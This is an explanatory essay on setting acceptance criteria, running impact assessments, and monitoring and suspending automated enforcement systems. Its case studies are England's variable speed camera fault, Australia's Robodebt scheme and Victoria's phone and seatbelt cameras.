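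Random checks also work badly when errors cluster. If one kerb out of 500 is wrong on the map, a random sample of 300 tickets may include none from that kerb. Since checking a location takes only a few minutes, the agency should send a test vehicle past every camera, or along every bus route, at least once.

### Acceptance criteria for an invented city

The agency should set its pass marks before it sees any results. Once it has paid for the cameras and announced a date, it will be inclined to excuse a near miss. Karanicolas cites the legal scholar Cary Coglianese's observation that AI regulation lacks clear performance standards, so regulators require procedures instead. Pass marks provide such a standard for a single system.

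An invented city plans seatbelt cameras that will fine drivers automatically when the software is confident and pass doubtful cases to a person. Its council publishes four criteria in advance:

- at least 99% of the automatic fines must be right
- no more than 2% may be wrong in any one group or condition
- the city must correct 90% of wrongful penalties, refund included, within 14 days of the complaint
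- the software may abstain on no more than 15% of apparent breaches, which is as many as the reviewers can handle.

In an eight-week shadow run, the software finds 50,000 apparent breaches. It would have fined 44,000 drivers and passed 6,000 cases to a person. A panel then checks 1,000 of the would-be fines from each of four conditions.

| Condition | Share of all fines | Wrong, out of 1,000 checked |
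| --- | --- | --- |
| Day, light clothing | 45% | 2 |
| Day, dark clothing | 30% | 6 |
| Night, light clothing | 15% | 4 |
| Night, dark clothing | 10% | 38 |

Weighting each error rate by its share of the fines gives an overall error rate of 0.71%. The figure for corrections comes from the timed rehearsal.

| Criterion | Target | Result | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | At least 99% | 99.3% | Pass |
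| Worst-group error | At most 2% | 3.8% | Fail |
| 90% of wrongful penalties corrected | Within 14 days | Within 23 days | Fail |
| Abstention | At most 15% | 12% | Pass |

A council that had asked only about overall accuracy would have launched the system. The slow corrections are easy to fix, because the post room was forwarding paper appeals once a week. The errors at night are harder to fix. If the software abstained on every driver in dark clothing at night, another 4,400 cases would go to reviewers and the abstention rate would reach 21%. Dropping those cases would save the reviewers' time, but drivers in dark clothing could then go unbelted at night without risk of a penalty. The city could hire more reviewers and openly raise the abstention limit, or buy better lighting for the cameras and test them again. The new test needs new cases, because engineers can adjust the software until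 it gets the same 4,000 right.

The numbers are political choices, and another council might reasonably require 99.9%. A failed misuse rehearsal should also block the launch, no matter how accurate the cameras are.

### What governments require

Canada, Queensland and the European Union each have an official assessment that could apply to an automated enforcer.

| | Who must do it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
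| Canada | Federal departments | At the start of design and again before launch |
| Queensland | State agencies | Early and throughout a system's life, though the guidance doesn't say how often |
| European Union | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk AI | Before first use, with the duty starting in December 2027 |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is the most developed impact assessment. It is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can take 15% off its risk score. The final score puts the system at one of four levels, and higher levels require more demanding peer review and more human involvement in decisions.

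Suppose a project scores 90 points for risk, which is 53% of the maximum and makes it "high impact". If the department also earns 62 points for mitigation, the project's risk score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and it becomes "moderate impact". Promising more safeguards can therefore reduce the outside scrutiny that would show whether they work. Departments are also instructed to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department can lower its risk score by not knowing about an unmitigated danger. It would be more cautious to give unknown answers the highest score.

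Departments must publish the final assessment, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new one after any significant modification. But the rules apply only to federal departments, so they don't cover a Canadian city's speed cameras.

Queensland began using cameras to detect phone and seatbelt offences before it had fully assessed their ethical risks. The state introduced its AI policy and a tool called the Foundational AI Risk Assessment in September 2024. A year later, the Queensland Audit Office found that the transport department had still not done a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras. The department had assessed privacy, data security, discrimination and accountability, mostly in privacy reviews that predated the policy, but it could not know whether it had found all the ethical risks. The auditors also found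 that the department had no central list of its AI systems, and that the state's guidance did not say whether agencies should assess systems already in use. The department agreed to the audit's recommendations.

The ethical assessment might not have caught Queensland's best-documented error, the wrongly doubled demerit points. Catching it required a test case with a hypothetical driver who had the right combination of offences. An assessment is more useful for raising questions about who could be harmed and who is responsible.

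Article 27 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires an agency to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment". The agency must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if those risks occur, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national regulator. In similar cases the agency may rely on an earlier assessment, even one by the supplier, but this is risky when a fault depends on local signs or maps. Article 27 exempts high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, including safety components used to manage road traffic, so some high-risk traffic systems might be exempt.

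The EU has postponed these duties, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including limits on live facial recognition by police |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

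The duties for listed uses, which according to the National Law Review include law enforcement, would otherwise have started in August 2026. They were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. A city that installs cameras in the meantime would be wise to do the assessment voluntarily, since it is cheaper to change a contract before signing it.

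None of the three assessments sets a maximum rate of wrongful penalties above which a system may not launch. An agency could carefully complete any of them and still turn on the invented city's cameras when 3.8% of the fines they issue at night to drivers in dark clothing are wrong.

### Whether assessments change designs

The evidence from Canada mostly covers whether departments do the assessments and who reads them. Early compliance was weak. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a Globe and Mail report that only one assessment had come in, from the Treasury Board, and that the defence department had skipped an assessment. More have followed. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who uses the published assessments to understand the systems that affect his clients. This is useful, but it comes after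 the government has built the system.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares an assessment of a Canadian visa system with applicants' experience of it. The system sorts visitor-visa applications from abroad by risk, which affects how officers handle them. The assessment emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited impacts. On Reddit, applicants were comparing their cases to try to work out the criteria. The assessment poorly captured the long waits and uncertainty that mattered a great deal to them. People who post about visas on Reddit may be unusually anxious or unlucky, but a timed rehearsal with real applicants would have tested for these problems.

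The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat received 20 submissions when it consulted on its rules. Respondents generally supported its proposals, but for future reviews they asked for better assessments, stronger oversight and a study of whether the existing requirements work.

Canada requires every department to complete the questionnaire twice, once at the start of design and once before launch. The government could compare the two versions to see what changed in between, but departments have to publish only the final one, so readers can't tell whether the assessment improved the system or merely described it.

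Trials of working systems have a clearer record of leading to changes, at least in baseball, where the league repeatedly changed its automated strike zone in response to seven years of trials. An assessment would be more likely to lead to changes if the agency had to report how many cases it tested, how many errors it found, and what it changed before launch.

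## Detecting errors in use and stopping the system

Tests before launch can't find a fault that an upgrade introduces years later. England had long used cameras to enforce variable speed limits when an upgrade that began in 2019 put some of the cameras out of sync with their signs. Ministers didn't find out for six years, and the government abandoned the cameras a year after that.

### England's variable speed cameras

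On some English motorways, overhead signs lower the speed limit when traffic builds up and raise it when the road clears. The speed cameras have to follow each change and give drivers time to react. Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* explains that a ten-second grace period is supposed to stop a camera from activating just after a change.

After the upgrade, there was sometimes a slight delay between the signs and the cameras. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Lightwood says this caught out two groups of drivers. Some didn't get enough time to slow down when the limit fell. Others broke the old limit after the sign had changed and that limit no longer applied.

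The fault was rare, affecting about one activation in 2,260, and the errors were spread across 154 cameras and 22 police forces. A typical force would have received around two wrong cases a month among roughly 5,000 activations. Drivers would also have had trouble noticing the pattern, because few people can prove what a sign showed when they passed under it, and many would assume they had misread it.

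| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | National Highways, the government company that runs England's motorways, begins upgrading the cameras |
| January 2025 | National Highways first hears of a problem |
| 10 September 2025 | After a challenge to a speeding case, National Highways tells the transport department about a fault on the M5 |
| 13 October 2025 | Ministers learn that the fault is national |
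| 17 October 2025 | National Highways tells its supplier to stop sending variable-speed data to the police |
| 15 December 2025 | National Highways tells the public |
| 17 November 2026 | The government reveals a second suspected fault and announces that the Home Office is withdrawing its approval of the cameras |

The government asked Tracey Westall to review what had gone wrong. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026), a sharply critical blog post, quotes her main findings. Westall counted ten missed opportunities to bring the problem under control between the first report and the public announcement. She found that National Highways made wrong assumptions about the cause and scale of the fault, made little use of data to check them, and did not follow its own crisis procedures. Some people's concerns went unheard. Senior leaders "did not grasp ownership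 of the issue as swiftly and decisively" as they should have.

If the wrong activations came at a steady rate, roughly 400 to 500 of them happened between the first report in January and the pause in October. National Highways eventually counted the wrong activations back to 2021, so it must have had the records needed to find them. According to Highways Magazine, it developed a "data check" on cases before prosecution. A program that compared the signs' records with the cameras' every night might have found the fault within days of it first occurring.

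Westall is a non-executive director of the transport department, which was itself involved in the events, so she was not a complete outsider. The Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) limited her to examining the conduct of National Highways and its dealings with suppliers, and ruled out apportioning blame. The listed scope did not include the Home Office's approval process, even though courts rely on it when they accept a camera's evidence.

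### Why type approval missed the fault

Type approval is the government's confirmation that a model of device is reliable enough for its records to count as evidence in court. The Home Office's *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2022) sets out the current rules, though the 2019 upgrade came under an earlier edition. An independent laboratory, paid by the manufacturer, tests one or more production models. Once the Home Office has approved the model, prosecutors can use an automatic camera's records without corroborating evidence. The manufacturer then needs the Home Office's permission to change any part, including the software, and each device should have its calibration checked every year.

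The handbook requires an automatic camera to measure each car's speed by two independent methods and reject the case if the results differ by more than 10%. Testers check the second method with at least 500 measurements.

In England the cameras compared correctly measured speeds with the wrong limit. Avon and Somerset Police's *M4/M5 Smart HADECS3X Speed* lists calibration certificates for cameras of this model from 2021/22 to 2025/26, the years of the fault. A camera could pass every annual check of its speed measurement and still apply a limit that had just changed.

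The Home Office knew that signs mattered. When it approved an earlier model, it restricted the approval to cameras operating with two named types of sign (Home Office, 2008). The current handbook also requires each offence record to include direct evidence of the limit on display. But approving a camera and a sign as a pair doesn't show that the link between them works every time on every road. In a House of Lords debate, Lord Hendy, a transport minister, blamed the "interaction of two systems" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

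Even 500 randomly timed comparisons of sign and camera would probably have missed a fault this rare. The handbook describes, but does not require, a safeguard in which the camera system photographs the signs and uses software to read the limit. A picture of the sign taken at the same moment as the picture of the car would let the driver and the police check what limit was displayed.

### The cost of stopping

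In October 2025 the National Police Chiefs' Council told the affected forces to cancel cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. The police cancelled tens of thousands of places on speed awareness courses and dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions, according to Lightwood.

Most of those drivers had probably been speeding. If the police dropped 30,000 cases and the fault affected one in 2,260, only about 13 of the cases were wrong. The police would then have let off more than 2,000 guilty drivers for each innocent driver they cleared, far more than the ten to one in Blackstone's ratio.

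A broad pause was sensible at first, when nobody could say which cases were sound. In principle, the police could have used the signs' own records to drop every case within a minute before or after a change in the limit, and pursued the rest. With twelve changes a day, this would have given up 24 minutes of enforcement, less than 2% of the day. But this narrower stop would have been safe only if National Highways fully understood the fault, and later tests found a second suspected fault from the same upgrade.

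The pause became harder to defend the longer it lasted. In December 2025 ministers announced that they had an approved solution. *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) reports that ten months later the roads minister, Justin Madders, said the solution was still "undergoing thorough testing". The affected cameras covered 440 miles of road. National Highways paid for more traffic patrols, and the police used mobile cameras and average-speed cameras, but these were substitutes for a network the government had bought because it worked continuously.

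The new tests led the Home Office to revoke the cameras' type approval, and National Highways ended its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility, for their use in enforcement. AutoSpies' *UK Dismantles Errant Speed Cameras After Issuing Over 2,600 Bogus Tickets* (2026), which reproduces the opening of an Auto Express article, quotes Madders as saying that ministers would not accept even a "hypothetical risk" of incorrect prosecutions. Taken literally, that standard would close every speed camera, because none has an error rate of zero. The better reason for revoking approval was that the same upgrade had produced two suspected faults, and nobody could be confident there wasn't a third. The article also mentions a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds that may have let some speeding drivers escape after a limit fell.

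Ministers kept the October pause secret for two months so that drivers would not speed while the cameras were off. Their worry was reasonable, since Graham and colleagues had linked English speed cameras to fewer collisions. But the secrecy also left wrongly punished drivers with points on their licences, unaware that they could challenge them. The government could have better protected both these drivers and other road users by restoring licences as soon as it identified the drivers affected, even before a general announcement.

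### Retesting after every change

In September 2026 the police in Colorado Springs said they had found more than 2,000 incorrect speed-camera citations. A software update had caused drivers to be double-charged (Blyn, 2026, *Over 2,000 Colorado Springs speeders accidentally double-charged due to software update*). A reviewer who checked only the photographs and speeds would have had no reason to reject these citations, because the mistake was in the charge.

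The standard precaution is a regression test, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The agency keeps a few thousand old cases, runs them through both the old and the new software, and compares every output, including the verdict, the amount, the date and the number of notices. If an update isn't supposed to alter any fines, even one difference should block it. For the first few days after the update, the agency can also hold new notices overnight while someone compares the average fine and the number of notices per driver with the week before, which would immediately reveal a doubling of either.

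Changes other than software updates need this too. A city may replace a sign, redraw a map or amend a rule. A company that hosts a language model may switch its customers to a newer version while the agency's policy stays the same, so the agency should make sure its contract fixes the version and requires notice of any change.

Replaying old cases would probably not have exposed the fault in England, because the speed limit stored with each case could itself be out of date. Changes to equipment that has to work with other equipment also need testing on the road.

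### Robodebt and the appeals that changed nothing

The fault in England took years to surface because few people could see it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the method itself was flawed. Tribunal members pointed this out, but the government continued the scheme.

The scheme looked for welfare overpayments. Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, while the tax office holds a total for the year. The software divided the yearly total by the number of fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the person didn't supply payslips or other evidence to explain a difference, the government could treat the average as their real income and demand repayment.

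Suppose a student has no income from July to December and claims benefits, then finds a job that pays her A$26,000 by the end of June, when the Australian tax year ends. Averaging spreads that income over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 during the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported no income. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but people who need benefits for part of a year are unlikely to have steady earnings.

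People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could win. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, decided that an average alone did not prove a debt. The department accepted such defeats in individual cases and kept using the method on everyone else. It did not appeal them to the tribunal's higher level, where a public ruling might have settled the question. Decisions at the lower level were generally unpublished, so other people with the same kind of debt had no easy way to learn of them. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department reduced her debt to zero before the court could rule on it. The government stopped using averages as the only proof of a debt in November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's decision and in the same month that it conceded a second court case, brought by Deanna Amato.

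When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging did not fit the law. She also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The commission estimated that the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it recovered.

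A low overturn rate would not have excused any of this, because a single successful appeal can invalidate thousands of decisions. Some appeals succeed because of facts about one person, such as a medical emergency, but others succeed because a step that the system applies to everybody is wrong. For example, if an average can't prove one student's debt, every debt that rests only on an average is unproven. An official should read every reversal and check who else the reason applies to, as the Oversight Board asked Meta to do with wrongly banned images. An agency that settles a case to avoid a ruling should have to make the same check. Otherwise, it could hide its mistakes by settling with each claimant who challenges them.

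### Cameras with no baseline

An agency that eliminates wrongful penalties may still not know whether the correct ones do any good. In 2023, the Australian state of Victoria launched cameras to catch drivers using phones or not wearing seatbelts. Smy, in *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit*, reports that the state's Auditor-General later examined 308 camera sites and 188,493 infringements up to September 2025. The auditors concluded that the justice department could not tell whether the cameras were preventing crashes, injuries or deaths.

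The department had not collected figures on accidents linked to phones and seatbelts before the cameras started, so it had nothing to compare the later figures with. It had also changed the benefits it expected, although it disputed the auditors' description of some research estimates as targets. The police did not always record why they had chosen a site. The department relied on reports from Jenoptik, which operates the cameras, for the accuracy of its data.

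The audit noted that road deaths had risen since the programme began, but this is weak evidence against the cameras. Smy gives 277 deaths in 2023 and 288 in the latest twelve months, a difference small enough to be chance. Most road deaths also have causes that these cameras don't address, so the cameras may have prevented some deaths while other causes pushed the total up.

Better records would have made it possible to tell.

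| What to record | When | What it would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone and seatbelt offences per 1,000 vehicles, at camera sites and similar sites without cameras | Before launch, then every few months | Whether behaviour improved more where the cameras were |
| Serious crashes in which a phone or a missing seatbelt played a part | For several years before launch and ever since | Whether better behaviour led to fewer injuries |
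| Vehicles checked, as well as fines issued | From the first day | Whether fewer fines mean better driving or just less checking |
| The reason for choosing each site | At the time | Whether the comparison sites are really similar |
| The expected benefit and its deadline | Before launch, with later changes marked | Whether the programme met its original aim |

Victoria's figures work out to about 1.2 infringements per camera-hour. Without the number of passing vehicles, even a steady fall in that rate might only reflect lighter traffic. The first row of the table would have been easy to fill in, because the cameras can measure behaviour during a shadow run. If the state had then switched on the sites in random order, it could have compared active sites with those not yet switched on, much as the New York study did with cameras that started at different times.

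An agency also needs to know the benefit of its system to decide whether to stop it. An agency that finds wrongful fines has to weigh them against the number of injuries its cameras prevent, which Victoria's justice department could not have given.

### A procedure for monitoring and stopping

Monitoring should begin with records that already exist. Every night, a program can compare each new case with a source other than the camera, such as the signs' log, the register of legal speed limits or the previous day's fines for the same car. Checking all six million activations takes little more work than checking a thousand. It doesn't depend on drivers complaining, and it can catch faults too rare to show up in a sample.

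People still have to check what computers can't, such as whether the dark object in a photograph is a phone. Suppose an agency has promised that no more than 1% of its fines will be wrong. Each month a panel checks 600 randomly chosen fines, including ones that nobody appealed, and the agency suspends its fines if 12 or more are wrong.

| True error rate | Chance of suspension in any month |
| --- | --- |
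| 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 54% |
| 3% | 95% |

An agency whose error rate is exactly at the permitted limit would suspend its fines needlessly about once in four years. An agency with three times that error rate would almost certainly have to suspend them within a month or two. With a larger sample, as in tests before launch, the agency could distinguish good months from bad ones more reliably.

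Random audits can miss one bad camera in a large network. Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reports that faults in two fixed cameras in Ireland invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences, slightly more than the number of wrong activations at all 154 English cameras. An alarm triggered by successful appeals can help detect such faults. For example, in a network of 150 cameras that each average one overturned fine a month, a fault might raise one camera's average to five.

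| Alarm when a camera's monthly reversals reach | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the faulty camera in a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 34 | 73% |
| 5 | 7 | 56% |
| 6 | 1 | 38% |

If an alarm only sends an engineer to look at the camera, 34 wasted trips a year are acceptable for finding faults sooner, and four is the best setting. If the alarm automatically suspended the camera, five or six might be better. These counts will not detect a fault that causes only a few errors at each of many cameras, so the agency should also pool reversals by cause. If two drivers in different police areas both say that the sign had just changed, their cases are worth investigating together. Because an appeal can take months, the agency should count challenges when they arrive as well as when they succeed.

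The agency should publish the name of one person, with a deputy, who can suspend penalties immediately without anyone's approval. That person's budget should not depend on fines, and they should not lose their job for a mistaken suspension made in good faith. National Highways could stop the flow of data by instructing its supplier, and it did so four days after ministers learned of the national fault. For nine months before that, nobody had been clearly responsible for the decision.

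A stopping rule set in advance makes it easier to decide to stop the system, because the person applying the rule doesn't have to argue that a particular fault is bad enough. The rule also needs to specify how much of the system to stop.

| What happens | What stops |
| --- | --- |
| A camera's record disagrees with an independent record | Penalties from that camera |
| A successful appeal rejects a step used in other cases | Every penalty that relies on that step |
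| The monthly audit finds 12 or more wrongful fines | All automatic fines |
| An update produces unexplained differences | The update |
| Nobody carries out the audit, or the log is missing | All automatic fines until the checks resume |

If engineers can't find the cause within a few days, the agency should stop everything else that uses the suspect software. The cameras can keep recording in the meantime, so that the agency can still pursue valid cases if engineers find the cause quickly. In England they would have little time, since the police usually have to send a speeding notice within 14 days. No one person should be able to restart the system alone. Somebody outside the agency should first confirm that engineers have found the cause, that the repair has passed a test on new cases, and that refunds for the old ones are under way.

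The refunds should go out without anyone having to apply. Robodebt's victims and England's drivers often had no way of knowing that a penalty was wrong, and a scheme that requires claims mainly repays people who follow the news. England got this part right. *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, the government's guidance for drivers, told them to wait for the police, who would contact them, refund their fines and remove any points.

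Losses beyond the fine were harder to recover. Lord Hendy told the House of Lords that drivers with evidence of other costs, such as from losing a licence, could contact National Highways. Lord Burnett objected that insurers often won't explain why a premium has risen. Hendy thought that comparing one year's premium with the next would count as evidence if only the points had changed. It would be simpler to pay every affected driver a standard sum for each year that wrongful points stayed on their licence, and let those with larger losses claim the difference.

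The agency should start with anyone still banned from driving. Finding everyone a fault affected requires keeping some information longer than privacy rules might otherwise allow. The agency could delete the photographs on time but keep the case number, camera, software version and outcome. A separate body could hold the names and addresses and release them only so that refunds can be paid.
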